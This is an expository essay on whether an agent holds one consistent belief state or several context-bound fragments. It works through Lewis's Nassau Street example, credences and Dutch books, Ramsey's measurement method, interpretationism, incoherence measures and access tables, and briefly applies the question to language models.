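# Whether an agent has one real belief or many beliefs that depend on context

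## What is being asked, and the terms needed to ask it

People often say one thing and act on another, or answer the same question differently in different settings. Philosophers disagree about how to describe what such a person believes. On one view, a single picture of the world guides everything the person does at a given time, and any behaviour that does not fit it needs another explanation. On a rival view, the person has several pictures and uses each only on some occasions. Some philosophers doubt that every case has an answer. The dispute now extends to language models, the programs behind chatbots, which can give different answers to the same question within a minute.

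### Nassau Street

A common example comes from the philosopher David Lewis. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), he recalled once believing that Nassau Street in Princeton, New Jersey, ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel.

By "roughly" Lewis meant to within 20 degrees. A street within 20 degrees of east–west and a railway within 20 degrees of north–south differ in direction by at least 50 degrees, so the three beliefs cannot all be true.

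Lewis explains that he could hold all three beliefs because he never used them all together. His beliefs came in overlapping fragments, and he relied on different fragments in different situations. In one fragment, the street ran east–west and the railway ran parallel to it, while in the other, the railway ran north–south and the street ran parallel to that. Each fragment was consistent on its own. When the fragments came together, he immediately concluded that the street and railway both run roughly northeast–southwest, so the shared belief that they were parallel was true and the other two were false.

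Lewis told the story to make a point about logic. In classical logic a contradiction implies every statement, so if people believed everything that followed from their beliefs, anyone with contradictory beliefs would believe every statement. Some logicians wanted to block this by weakening the rules of inference. Lewis was inclined to keep the rules and limit which beliefs they apply to together. On his account, a person believes a claim if it is true according to at least one fragment of their beliefs, and they avoid drawing arbitrary conclusions by not reasoning from a mixture of fragments. Lewis therefore believed each of the three claims about Princeton but did not believe their conjunction.

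Lewis's recollection is one paragraph long and does not report what he did on which occasion. The philosopher Andy Egan later filled that in by imagining which way Lewis would have pointed for north from the street and from the train. The case clearly illustrates what it would be to have two sets of beliefs, but it is weak evidence that anybody has them, since Lewis's past can be described in other ways. Telling those descriptions apart requires some vocabulary.

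### Belief, judgement and disposition

In philosophy, to believe something is to take it to be the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) notes that the word does not imply doubt or long reflection in this sense, though it sometimes does in ordinary English. For example, people believe that they have heads. They also believe far more than they could have in mind at once.

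A judgement, unlike a belief, is an event in which someone consciously affirms a claim. When Lewis was asleep, he still believed that Nassau Street ran east–west, but he was not judging anything. The difference matters because someone can sincerely judge a claim true and then behave for the rest of the day as if it were false, and philosophers disagree about whether that person believes it.

A disposition is a tendency to act, think or feel in a certain way when certain conditions hold. Salt in a dry jar has the disposition to dissolve in water. Somebody who believes that a shop is open is typically disposed to say so when asked, to set off with a shopping bag, and to feel surprised if the door is locked. Some philosophers hold that believing consists in having such dispositions. Others hold that the belief is something stored in the mind, and that the dispositions are its effects.

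No single piece of behaviour settles what a person believes. Two people who both expect rain will act differently if one of them likes getting wet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong but has good reason to keep quiet, so her silence doesn't show that she approves. When a person's words and actions conflict, fear, politeness or an unusual desire may fully explain the conflict, and the person may have only one belief.

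### Credence and coherence

A credence is a degree of belief written as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). A common definition uses betting. An agent's credence in a claim is the highest price, in dollars, that she would pay, or on some versions should pay, for a bet that returns one dollar if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. If she thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed, her credence that it is open is 0.75, and she would pay at most 75 cents for a bet that it is open.

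Credences are coherent when they obey the rules of probability. One of those rules is that the credences in a claim and in its negation sum to 1. Suppose that an agent has credence 0.7 that it will rain tomorrow and credence 0.5 that it will not. She pays 70 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it rains, and 50 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it stays dry. That is $1.20 spent. Exactly one of the bets wins, so she receives $1.00 and loses 20 cents whatever happens. (If her two credences had summed to less than 1, say 0.3 and 0.5, a bookmaker could buy the same bets from her: she would take in 80 cents and owe a dollar.)

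A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss to one side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out the general theorem that any set of betting prices that breaks the rules of probability permits a Dutch book. The converse theorem is that prices that obey the rules do not permit one, given some restrictions on which bets count.

The example shows that the agent puts two values on the same thing. The pair of bets is worth exactly a dollar whether or not it rains, but she has priced it at $1.20. Incoherent people don't necessarily go broke, because an agent can refuse to bet, never meet a clever bookmaker, or meet an incompetent one who takes the wrong side of both bets and hands her a certain profit.

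Suppose an observer sees only the two purchases. At least three different explanations fit them, all with the same 20-cent loss. The agent might have a single incoherent set of credences all day, 0.7 in rain and 0.5 in no rain. She might have two coherent sets, with 0.7 in rain and 0.3 in no rain at the office and 0.5 in each at home, and have bought one bet in each place. Or she might have heard a new forecast between the purchases and lowered her credence in rain from 0.7 to 0.5.

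Credence and belief may be different attitudes, rather than finer and coarser measures of the same one. Someone with one ticket in a large fair lottery can have credence 0.9999 that it will lose and still treat the matter as open. The same person can believe outright that her son is at school, even though her credence in that is lower. Philosophers disagree about what to make of such cases, but they are a reason not to infer that someone believes a claim just because her credence in it is above one half.

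### Three ways to seem inconsistent

The agent who heard a new forecast changed her mind. She had one set of beliefs in the morning and another in the afternoon, so we don't need several simultaneous sets to describe her. But Egan (2021) points out in *Fragmented Models of Belief* that, for this explanation to work, the later beliefs should be ones the agent could plausibly have reached from the earlier ones by updating. If someone's opinion flips every time he boards a train and flips back when he gets off, with no new information in between, saying that he keeps changing his mind describes the pattern but does little to explain it.

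A person can also hold information and fail to bring it to mind. Egan gives an example from a friend, who is watching a film at home during a thunderstorm when the power fails. The friend decides he may as well check his email, climbs the stairs and tries to switch on the computer. Nothing happens, and he slaps his forehead. He would have said at once that a computer doesn't work in a power cut if someone had asked him at almost any other moment. But he climbed the stairs deliberately, and doing so made sense only if the computer was going to work.

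Lewis reported that he simultaneously held beliefs that contradicted each other. The conflict was between the standing beliefs themselves, each of which he was prepared to act on in the right situation.

One rough way to tell these cases apart is to see how each person responds to a reminder. When the woman with the forecast is reminded of her earlier view, she shrugs because she no longer holds it. When Egan's friend is reminded about the power cut, he drops his plan, but he has no settled opinion to revise. When Lewis is reminded of all three of his beliefs at once, he has to give up at least one. The test is far from perfect because it relies on what people do after someone has intervened. A person who has just learned that two of his answers clash may make up a new view on the spot and report it as the one he had all along.

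### Four meanings of "really believes"

A natural question about the man on the stairs is what he really believes. This combines several questions that can have different answers.

The question may be about causes. Most contemporary philosophers of mind broadly accept that a belief is, or involves, a representation stored in the mind that helps to produce behaviour. Suppose someone reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, doesn't think about it for days, and then mentions it to a child during a video about molluscs. The stored representation is part of the reason they mentioned it. For the man on the stairs, the question is then which stored information helped cause him to stand up. The answer is a fact about what is inside his head, and he might never have guessed it.

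Or the question may be which attribution best predicts what Egan's friend will do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system has whatever beliefs one must attribute to it, along with suitable desires, to capture the pattern in its behaviour, assuming it acts rationally. If a neighbour boards up her windows, stocks up on food and makes certain phone calls, the hypothesis that she expects a hurricane accounts for all of this. The best attribution for Egan's friend depends on what one wants to predict. "He thinks the computer will work" is a good guide to what he will do in the next thirty seconds, but a bad guide to his score on a quiz about household electricity.

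Sometimes people use "real belief" to mean the response that the agent would stand by on reflection. The man's slap on the forehead suggests that, when he notices both responses, he disowns the trip upstairs and stands by what he knows about power cuts. This standard works less well for Lewis. When he put his beliefs together, he gave up both "the street runs east–west" and "the railway runs north–south" and settled on a direction that was in neither fragment. Reflection gave him a new belief, so it could not show which of the old ones was the real one.

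The question may not have a single answer. Dennett and Donald Davidson, another philosopher who tied belief to interpretation, both accepted that two incompatible ways of attributing beliefs to someone may fit equally well, and then there may be no fact of the matter about which is correct. Eric Schwitzgebel describes in-between belief, where it is neither quite right to say that a person believes a claim nor quite right to deny it.

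Much of the apparent disagreement about belief comes from people answering different questions on this list, but some does not. Someone who thinks beliefs are stored causes of behaviour and someone who thinks they are patterns in behaviour will still disagree even if they agree on everything the man on the stairs did and said.

### The basic facts about language models

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a procedure for computing with them. Developers set the weights by training the model to continue text, mostly text that people have written, and then training it further to give useful replies. The weights normally stay fixed while the model is in use, but the context window varies. The context window is the text the model is currently working from. It consists of the user's question, any instructions from the company, and the conversation so far, including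 the model's own replies.

The procedure uses the weights and that text to compute a probability for every possible next token, which may be a whole word or only part of one. The software then usually picks a token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. If "yes" has probability 0.6 and "no" has 0.4, a hundred runs of the same prompt will give about sixty yeses and forty noes. A person who answered like that would seem very unsettled, but a model's answers may vary only because of sampling. The 0.6 is not necessarily a credence either, since it is the probability that a certain word comes next, and a word can be likely for reasons that have little to do with whether the answer is true.

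Sampling also makes two runs of one prompt soon diverge, because each continues from its own earlier words. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) therefore distinguishes the model, a particular set of weights, from an instance, the model together with a particular text in its context window. Instances of one model probably share many beliefs, if they have beliefs, because much of what they draw on comes from training. But they can also have different evidence. If a user pastes a news report into only one of two conversations, different answers are no more a contradiction than different answers from two people who have read different newspapers.

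A persona is a character that a model speaks and acts as. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an account in which the first stage of training gives a model a range of personas, and later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful "Assistant" that users normally meet. Text in the context window can bring out other personas. A model asked to play a medieval astronomer will explain that the sun goes round the earth, but this is hardly evidence that it has lost its knowledge of the solar system.

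With a language model, we first have to work out who or what the believer is. In Lewis's case, that was clear. A model's weights don't produce answers on their own, and *Where is the Mind?* (2026) treats a model as an abstract object that need not be running anywhere. Answers come from instances, and an instance usually answers in the voice of some persona. When two answers conflict, it is worth checking whether they came from the same believer before concluding that the believer is divided.

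## The view that an agent has one belief state

According to the one-state view, a single belief state at a time explains all of an agent's belief-guided behaviour. A belief state is one consistent picture of the world that guides some or all of what an agent does. The picture can be vague or wrong, and it can change overnight. But on this view, a person can't have two pictures at once, using one to give directions and the other to catch a train.

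### A map to steer by

In *General Propositions and Causality* (1929), Frank Ramsey called a belief "a map of neighbouring space by which we steer". The image suits the one-state view well, although Ramsey was not arguing against divided minds.

On this view, an agent's beliefs are like a single map that she uses for everything she does. When a driver learns that a bridge has closed, she marks it on the map once, and the mark changes her route to work, the time she tells a friend to expect her and where she buys bread. If she had a separate map for each activity, she would have to learn about the bridge several times. People usually do use what they learn in one activity when they turn to another.

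Assuming that an agent has one belief state also helps others predict what she will do. A neighbour who sees her take the long way round can infer that she thinks the bridge is closed, and can then predict that she will warn her friend. The prediction works because the same belief guides both the detour and the warning. An observer who could posit a new belief state for every action could explain any action afterwards but predict very little. These are good reasons to start by assuming one state, but they show only that information often spreads through the whole mind, not that it always does.

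Ramsey (1926), in *Truth and Probability*, also wanted to measure how strongly people believe things. He treated the degree of a belief as roughly the extent to which a person is prepared to act on it. He rejected the idea that strength of belief is the intensity of a feeling, because people feel almost nothing about what they take for granted.

### From choices to credences

One of Ramsey's examples is a traveller at a crossroads who thinks that one road is probably right and sets off along it. She then sees someone across the fields whom she could ask. The more confident she is, the shorter the detour she will make, so the longest detour she would make is a measure of her confidence. Let f(d) be the cost to her of walking a distance d to ask, r the value of reaching the right destination and w the value of reaching the wrong one. If d is the longest detour she would make, her credence that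 she is on the right road is

p = 1 − f(d) / (r − w)

Suppose the right destination is worth 100 to her, the wrong one is worth 20, and the longest detour subtracts 20 from the value of arriving. Then p = 1 − 20/80 = 0.75. At that credence, carrying on is worth 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 20 = 80, and asking is worth 100 − 20 = 80, so she has no preference.

The calculation works only if we already know how much she dislikes walking. If her dislike of the same detour measured 40, the same behaviour would show a credence of 0.5. Bets for money have a similar problem. An extra dollar matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, and some people enjoy gambling while others hate it. Ramsey added that offering someone a bet may change their opinion.

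His solution was to measure desire first. He needed a claim that the person doesn't care about in itself and to which she gives credence one half. The claim that a coin will land heads usually works. We offer her a bicycle if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, or the reverse bet. If she wants the bicycle but doesn't mind which bet she gets, her credence in heads is one half.

We can then use the coin to measure how much she values things. We assign 0 to getting nothing and 100 to getting the bicycle. If she is indifferent between a particular watch and a coin toss for the bicycle, the watch is worth 50 to her. If she is indifferent between a particular book and a coin toss for the watch, the book is worth 25. We can keep halving the intervals for as long as she is willing to answer.

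Once we know these values, we can measure her credence in other claims. Suppose she has no preference between the book for certain and a bet that gives her the bicycle if it snows tomorrow and nothing if it doesn't. The book is worth a quarter as much to her as the bicycle, so her credence in snow is 0.25.

Later writers proved more complete results of this kind, known as representation theorems. These theorems start from axioms about preferences. One is that a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Another, in most versions, is that she can compare any two options. If her preferences satisfy the axioms, we can describe her with one credence function, which gives a number to every claim, and one utility function, which gives a number to every outcome. She then always prefers the option with the higher expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes,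 each multiplied by her credence that the outcome will occur. *Bounded Rationality*, a text on decision theory, presents this pair of functions as an abstract model of a rational agent, whose credences change with new information from the senses.

Ramsey thought that the model fit real people only approximately. He said that psychologists had abandoned the theory of action behind it, but he defended the theory as still useful, like Newtonian mechanics. He left the mathematical details unfinished because completing them would be like "working out to seven places of decimals a result only valid to two". He also accepted that two ways of measuring the same belief may give slightly different numbers. A defender of one belief state can therefore accept small discrepancies without positing a second state.

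Larger discrepancies are harder to tolerate, because the theorems apply to a single ordering of preferences. The earlier agent's credence in rain was 0.7 at the office and 0.5 at home. At the office, she would rather have a bet that pays one dollar if it rains than 60 cents, but at home she would rather have the 60 cents. These preferences contradict each other in a single ordering, so no credence function fits both, though we can get a separate function for each place by ordering her preferences there separately. So we can use the theorems to work out what one belief state would look like in someone's choices, but we need other evidence that the choices all came from one state.

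### Davidson and Dennett on interpretation

Interpretationism is the view that to have certain beliefs and desires is to be well predicted or explained by the hypothesis that one has them and acts rationally. Davidson and Dennett defended versions of it, and their arguments give a reason to expect anyone who has beliefs to have a largely unified set of them.

Davidson asked how someone could come to understand a speaker from scratch. The interpreter can observe that a German speaker accepts the sentence "Es regnet" on wet days. But which sentences she accepts depends on both what they mean and what she believes. If "Es regnet" meant that the sun was shining, and she was always wrong about the weather, she would accept it on the same days. Davidson proposed assuming that she is mostly right and mostly consistent, and working out the meanings from there. He took Ramsey as a model because Ramsey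 had also had to work out two unknowns from one kind of evidence.

Davidson's principle of charity is the assumption that a speaker's beliefs are mostly true and consistent with one another. He thought that interpreters have to make this assumption. Suppose a man says that there is a badger in the bath, but denies that badgers are animals or that they are bigger than a matchbox. If he denies enough of this kind of thing, we stop thinking he has strange beliefs about badgers and start to doubt that he is talking about them. On Davidson's account, what a belief is about depends partly on the person's other beliefs, so a creature whose supposed beliefs mostly clashed would have no beliefs.

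Dennett came to a similar position by thinking about prediction. When we take what he called the intentional stance towards something, we assume it is rational and work out what it should believe and want in its situation. We then predict that it will act in the way that would get it what it wants if its beliefs were true. Someone playing chess against a computer does this when she expects it to save its queen, even if she knows nothing about the program.

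An interpreter who follows either of them and hears one answer that doesn't fit the rest will suspect a slip of the tongue before attributing two belief states to the speaker. But a largely rational set of beliefs can still be divided, as Lewis's beliefs about Princeton were. Davidson himself later argued that we can make sense of some irrational behaviour only by partitioning the mind into parts, each fairly rational. So interpretationism supports trying the hypothesis of one belief state first, and it counts against a mind in which every belief is isolated, but it allows for two or three large fragments.

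### How one state can produce conflicting behaviour

A forager is 98% sure that a mushroom is edible. She will bet a dollar on it at even odds, but she won't eat it. If she values the meal at 1 and being poisoned at −1,000, eating the mushroom has an expected value of 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 1,000 = −19.02. The bet has an expected value of 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96 dollars. A single credence explains both choices because the stakes are so different, though somebody who saw only her refusal to eat the mushroom might think she believed it was poisonous.

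Some conflict between a person's answers is noise. It is hard to put a number on confidence, so a person with a steady credence of 60% might say 55% on Monday and 65% on Tuesday. If noise is the whole explanation, her answers should scatter around the same average wherever someone asks her. If she says 70% every time at the office and 50% every time at home, noise alone doesn't explain the difference.

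Misreports and changes of mind can explain other conflicts, but these explanations are guesses unless an observer can find a motive for the misreport or new information that changed the agent's mind.

Finally, a belief may not have guided the behaviour at all. A driver who means to go to the supermarket on a Saturday might turn towards her office out of habit, without believing that the turn leads to the supermarket. The one-state view covers only behaviour that beliefs guide, so her wrong turn doesn't count against it.

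A defender could misuse this last explanation to dismiss any action that doesn't fit the view. A reasonable check is whether the behaviour depends on what the person wants. Most people would flinch at a loud bang even if someone paid them not to. But Egan's friend in the power cut would have stayed on the sofa if he hadn't wanted to check his email, so by any ordinary standard a belief guided him. A one-state theorist has to say that he lost his belief about the power cut for half a minute and got it back when the computer failed to start. That is possible, but it is an odd sort of forgetting, since he would have remembered if someone had asked him on the stairs whether the power was out.

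### A refused bet

An engineer says there is a 60% chance that her project will finish on time. A colleague offers her a bet in which she gains $2 if it does and loses $1 if it doesn't. She turns it down.

At a credence of 0.6, the expected gain is 0.6 × $2 − 0.4 × $1 = $0.80. The bet breaks even at the credence p for which 2p = 1 − p, which is one third. If someone who cared only about expected money refused the bet, her credence would have to be one third or lower.

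The engineer may have a credence of 0.6 and dislike risk. If so, she will refuse the bet if gaining $2 matters to her less than two thirds (0.4/0.6) as much as losing $1. This is a strong aversion for such a small sum. Economists often assume that the value of money grows with the logarithm of a person's wealth. On that assumption, she would refuse only if the dollar at risk was at least about three quarters of everything she owned. A dislike of gambling, or the reluctance to bother about trifles that Ramsey mentioned, would be a more believable explanation.

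Or she may have told her colleague 60% to keep the team cheerful when her actual credence was 0.25. The bet then has an expected value of 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.25, so she is right to refuse it.

She may instead have two belief states, one with a credence of 0.6 that guides what she says about the project and another with a credence of 0.25 that guides what she does with her money. This explanation of her refusal uses the same arithmetic as the explanation that she misreported her credence.

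The colleague can largely remove her attitude to risk by offering her a choice between two bets with the same prize. She can have $2 if the project finishes on time, or $2 if someone draws a red ball from an urn of 100 balls. She loses nothing either way. He changes the number of red balls until she has no preference. Whatever $2 is worth to her, it is worth about the same in both bets, so the proportion of red balls gives her credence. If she is indifferent at 60 red balls, she meant what she said, and she refused the first bet because of the risk or because she dislikes losing. If she is indifferent at 25, the credence that guides her choices is not 0.6. (This assumes that she has no special objection to betting on her own project, which some engineers would have.)

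A result of 25 red balls fits both the misreport and the second belief state. The colleague might try to separate them by charging her for inaccurate forecasts. The charge would be the square of the difference between her forecast and the outcome, with finishing on time counted as 1 and finishing late as 0. If her credence is 0.25, she expects to pay 0.31 if she says 60% and about 0.19 if she says 25%, so she has a reason to report her credence rather than be tactful. But the charge also turns her forecast into a bet, so she will also say 25% if she has a separate belief state for money.

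Her behaviour when nobody is watching and no money is involved would be more informative. If she was being tactful, only what she says to other people will fit 60%, while her private notes, her plans and her lack of surprise when the project slips will fit 25%. If she has two belief states, some of her private behaviour should fit 60% too. For example, she might plan next month's work alone at her desk on the assumption that the team will probably be free. A one-state theorist could still say that she changes her mind between planning alone and acting with money at stake, but would then have to find something she learned in between.

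### The nearest coherent credences

Suppose now that the agent with credences of 0.7 in rain and 0.5 in no rain has both at the same moment. One way to still describe her with a single credence function is to use the coherent function closest to her actual credences.

Under squared distance, the closest coherent credences are a = 0.6 in rain and b = 0.4 in no rain. These are the values that sum to 1 and minimize (0.7 − a)² + (0.5 − b)². Each credence falls by 0.1, so the squared distance is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. On a graph, the coherent pairs form a straight line, and (0.6, 0.4) is where the perpendicular from (0.7, 0.5) meets it.

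In *Unsettled Thoughts*, the philosopher Julia Staffel (2019) compares people with incoherent credences by measuring how far each person's credences are from the nearest coherent set, so a small slip counts for less than a large one. She also shows that different measures of distance can rank the same people differently.

One alternative is to add up the sizes of the changes without squaring them. De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, explain that this absolute distance equals the largest sure loss that a bookmaker can inflict when no single bet has a stake above one dollar. For credences of 0.7 and 0.5, the distance is 0.2, which matches the 20 cents the agent lost in the earlier Dutch book. But absolute distance doesn't determine a single repair, because changing the credences to 0.7 and 0.3, to 0.6 and 0.4, or to 0.5 and 0.5 takes the same total change of 0.2.

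The choice of measure can affect who counts as more incoherent. For example, two people might each have credences about rain, an election and a football match, which are unrelated. The first has credence 0.7 that it will rain and 0.5 that it won't, and is coherent about the rest. The second is slightly incoherent about all three, and her credences in each claim and its negation sum to 1.08. She is more incoherent than the first by absolute distance (0.24 against 0.2) but less incoherent by squared distance (0.0096 against 0.02).

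The repaired numbers might be a fair estimate of what the agent believes if her incoherence is noise. If she has an underlying credence of 0.6 in rain, and her answers of 70% for rain and 50% for no rain each contain an independent error of about the same size, then the nearest coherent pair by squared distance, 0.6 and 0.4, is the standard statistical estimate of her credences. Researchers rely on a similar idea when they test language models for a latent variable, a quantity that they infer from several observed responses. If the incoherence is noise, further answers from the agent should scatter around 0.6 and 0.4. If she keeps saying 70% and 50%, and bets accordingly, then the repaired numbers make her beliefs look more coherent than they are.

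The repaired credences might instead be what she ought to believe. This view has some support, because the repair makes her more accurate whether or not it rains. If inaccuracy is the sum of the squared errors of her two credences, the repair lowers it from 0.34 to 0.32 if it rains and from 0.74 to 0.72 if it stays dry. De Bona and Staffel (2017), in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters*, prove more generally that, for suitable pairs of incoherence and inaccuracy measures, certain ways of becoming less incoherent always improve accuracy.

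But a guaranteed improvement may not be the best one available. Konek's *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* discusses Joshua, who knows that a coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads. He has credence 0.2 in heads, as he should, but also 0.2 in tails. The nearest coherent credences by squared distance are 0.5 in each, but his evidence supports 0.2 in heads and 0.8 in tails.

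Konek then gives Joshua a choice. One option pays 3 if the coin lands heads and 4 if it lands tails, while the other loses 1 on heads and pays 6 on tails. If Joshua uses his credence of 0.2 in heads, the first option is worth 3.8 and the second 4.6, so he chooses the second, which is the better choice given the real chances. After the repair, the options are worth 3.5 and 2.5, so he chooses the first. He would also choose the first if he used his unrepaired credence of 0.2 in tails. His two credences together don't determine what he will do, a point that defenders of fragmentation emphasize.

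Joshua's case counts against both readings of the repaired numbers. Credences of 0.5 wrongly predict what he does when he relies on his credence in heads, and they don't reflect what he knows about the coin. Staffel never advised adopting the nearest coherent credences on every occasion. As Konek notes, she says her theory is for evaluating credences and isn't enough by itself to determine how a particular person should change them. De Bona and Staffel add that someone who discovers the source of an error should correct it. If the agent with the rain forecast finds that her 0.5 came from yesterday's newspaper, she should change it to 0.3 and leave the 0.7 alone.

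### Trading belief against desire

Even a perfectly coherent agent raises a problem, because different combinations of belief and desire can lead to the same choices. Suppose Ann thinks rain is 60% likely and values a dollar at 1 in any weather. Ben thinks rain is 50% likely and values a dollar at 1.2 if it rains and 0.8 if it stays dry. A dollar paid only if it rains has an expected value of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for Ann and 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 for Ben. A dollar paid only if it stays dry has an expected value of 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 for Ann and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for Ben. Ann and Ben will therefore make the same choice about any bet on the weather.

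Ramsey's procedure could distinguish Ann from Ben, but only if the prizes included the weather. In the first offer, heads brings rain and a dollar, and tails brings a dry day and no dollar. The second offer is the same except that the dollar comes with tails instead of heads. Ben prefers the first offer, and Ann has no preference. Nobody can make these offers, and Ramsey imagined an experimenter with the power of the Almighty. We could ask Ann and Ben to imagine the offers, but then we would be relying on what they say rather than what they choose.

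Zynda (2000) takes the worry further in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*. Unless we assume from the start that people maximise expected utility, the preferences in a representation theorem also fit degrees of belief that break the rules of probability. For example, if Ann's credences were replaced with their squares, 0.36 and 0.16, and she weighed each outcome by the square root of her degree of belief in it, she would choose exactly as before. Zynda concludes that someone we can represent as having probabilities doesn't necessarily have them. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, also argue that these theorems can't tell us what credences and utilities are.

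An interpretationist can reply that nobody attributes beliefs on the basis of bets alone. If Ann and Ben have both just read a forecast that gives a 60% chance of rain, it is reasonable to attribute a credence of 0.6 to both, unless we find some reason why Ben would want money more on a wet day, such as a leaking roof. The squared credences change no prediction, so the interpretationist can treat them as the same beliefs on another scale, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit are two scales for temperature. If two interpretations still fit equally well once all the evidence is in, there may be no fact about which is correct, as Davidson and Dennett accepted.

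The reply rules out many of the stranger combinations, but it makes the one-state view harder to test. An interpreter who assumes that people are coherent, and adjusts the credences and desires he or she attributes to them to fit that assumption, will nearly always find one belief state. The interpreter could attribute to the engineer a credence of 0.6 and a dread of losing money, or a credence of 0.25 and a tactful manner. Finding one state this way is weak evidence that she has only one.

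A better test would be to infer an agent's credences and desires from some of her choices, hold them fixed, and use them to predict choices she hasn't made yet, including some in a different setting. If one set of credences and desires predicts her choices at home and at the office as well as two sets would, there is no reason to attribute a second belief state to her.

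## The view that an agent has several belief states

Fragmentation is the view that an agent can have several belief states at once, each guiding different behaviour. Lewis described his own mind this way when he recalled his conflicting beliefs about Nassau Street. On this view, each of a person's actions may reflect a consistent picture of the world, though not always the same one.

Robert Stalnaker, who developed the view alongside Lewis, wrote in *Inquiry* (1984) that an agent might be in two stable belief states at the same time and display them in different kinds of situations. The agent would have both states all the time rather than switch between them, just as a wine glass on a shelf is disposed both to ring if tapped and to shatter if dropped. Even while asleep, a person could be disposed to point one way for north when on the street and another way when on the train.

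Stalnaker also wanted to explain why people miss the consequences of what they believe. He took a belief's content to be the set of possible worlds (complete ways things could be) in which the belief is true. Suppose a football fan believes that it is raining, and that rain means the match is off. The match is off in every world where both beliefs are true, so if the fan has only one belief state, he already believes that the match is off. But people with these two beliefs sometimes set out for the stadium. Stalnaker could say that the beliefs belong to different belief states, and that the fan has not combined them.

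Seth Yalcin (2018) updated Ramsey's image of belief as a map by which we steer. In Yalcin's version, a person has an atlas and steers by different pages on different occasions.

### A forgotten name and a bad adviser

Egan imagines Lucille, who has seen *The Sound of Music*. If someone asks her the name of the youngest von Trapp child, she hesitates and says that she doesn't know. If someone asks whether the name was Gretl, she says yes, of course. Both questions call for the same piece of information. If she had a high credence that the name was Gretl before anyone asked, that would explain why she says yes but not why she hesitates. A low credence would explain why she hesitates but not why she says yes.

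In *Fragmentation and information access* (2019), the philosophers Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo compare memories like Lucille's to a phone book to illustrate that what people can do with information depends on how they can access it. They recall that computer hackers in the early 1980s prized "reverse" phone books, which listed entries by number. An ordinary phone book contained the same entries, but a hacker who had only a number would have had to read hundreds of pages to find the name.

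The man who went upstairs to use his computer during a power cut also seems to need two belief states, one to explain his trip and another to explain why he slapped his forehead.

A one-state theorist could try to explain both cases by saying that Lucille and the man each lose a belief and then regain it. That is harder with Ron, a chess player whom Egan adapts from Stalnaker. Ron plays expert chess in the common room while giving his classmates sincere but terrible advice about their games. His moves make sense only if he has many true beliefs about strategy, while his advice makes sense only if he has many false ones. He is doing both at once, so he has no time to change his mind.

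By the test that separates flinching from deliberate action, beliefs guide Ron's play as well as his advice, because his moves depend on what he wants. If he decided to let a child win, he would know which moves to avoid. This would answer a one-state theorist who replied that Ron's play is a skill and that beliefs guide only his advice.

### Why one inconsistent state doesn't help

A single belief state that can contain contradictions may seem simpler than several belief states. Lewis would then have one picture of Princeton that contained all three of his conflicting beliefs.

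Egan replies that Lewis doesn't behave like someone with an impossible picture of Princeton. Such a person might choose directions at random, or start reading about exotic geometries, but their behavior is hard to predict. We normally predict that people will do what would get them what they want if their beliefs were true, and no action does that if the beliefs can't all be true. Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021), in *The Fragmentation of Belief*, ask how someone would manage to wash if she believed that her bathtub both was and wasn't full of snakes.

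Egan imagines Lewis pointing confidently across the street for north when he is on Nassau Street, and along the tracks when he is on the train. In each place, Lewis acts like someone with a consistent view of the town. A single inconsistent belief state doesn't explain why he shows one consistent pattern of behaviour on the street and another on the train.

Incoherent credences raise a similar problem, as with Konek's Joshua, whose choice depended on which of his two credences he used. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, give the example of someone who has to press a piano key with a finger of her left hand. Her ring finger is the second from the left and the fourth from the right. If her credences are incoherent, she may expect a better result from "using the second finger from the left" than from "using the fourth finger from the right", although these are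 the same act. A theory of her choices has to specify which description of the act to use.

A defender of the single inconsistent state could add a rule about which beliefs Lewis uses where. The rule would pick out one consistent set of beliefs for the street and another for the train, so the theory would differ from fragmentation only in name.

### Building the model

The simplest way to represent a divided mind is to use a set of credence functions instead of one. Lewis has two, one for each fragment. Both give high credence to the claim that the street and the railway are parallel, so he acts on that belief wherever he is.

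But a set of credence functions leaves out when Lewis uses each one. Egan imagines a counterpart who has the same two functions but uses them in the opposite places. Lewis and his counterpart would point in different directions both on the street and on the train. To distinguish the two men, we can pair each credence function with the circumstances in which the person uses it.

Pairs aren't enough, because Ron uses two belief states in the same room at the same time. Each entry also has to name the kind of behaviour that the state guides. Ron has one entry for choosing his own moves in the common room and another for advising other players there. The full list of entries describes his total belief system.

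Egan suggests also specifying the evidence that each state responds to. If everything people learned went into all their belief states, the states would become more and more alike, and it would be hard to see how they had ever come to differ. Lucille presumably learned Gretl's name from the film. If the name had gone into all her belief states, she could have answered the first question.

### An access table for Lucille

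Elga and Rayo call such a list an access table. Each row gives a circumstance or purpose and the information that the agent can use immediately in it. In their decision theory, that information takes the form of a coherent credence function. Here is a short access table for Lucille with invented numbers:

| Circumstance and purpose | Gretl | Marta | Another name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone asks for the name, and she tries to produce it | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
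| Someone asks whether it was Gretl, and she answers yes or no | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Elga and Rayo propose that an agent should choose whatever has the highest expected utility according to the row she is in. Suppose Lucille is on a quiz show that pays $10 for a right answer, $3 for passing and nothing for a wrong answer. If the host asks for the name, saying "Gretl" has an expected value of 0.20 × $10 = $2, so she should pass. If the host asks whether the name was Gretl, saying yes has an expected value of 0.97 × $10 = $9.70, so she should answer. A single credence in Gretl could not explain both choices, because it would have to be below 0.3 for her to pass and above 0.3 for her to answer.

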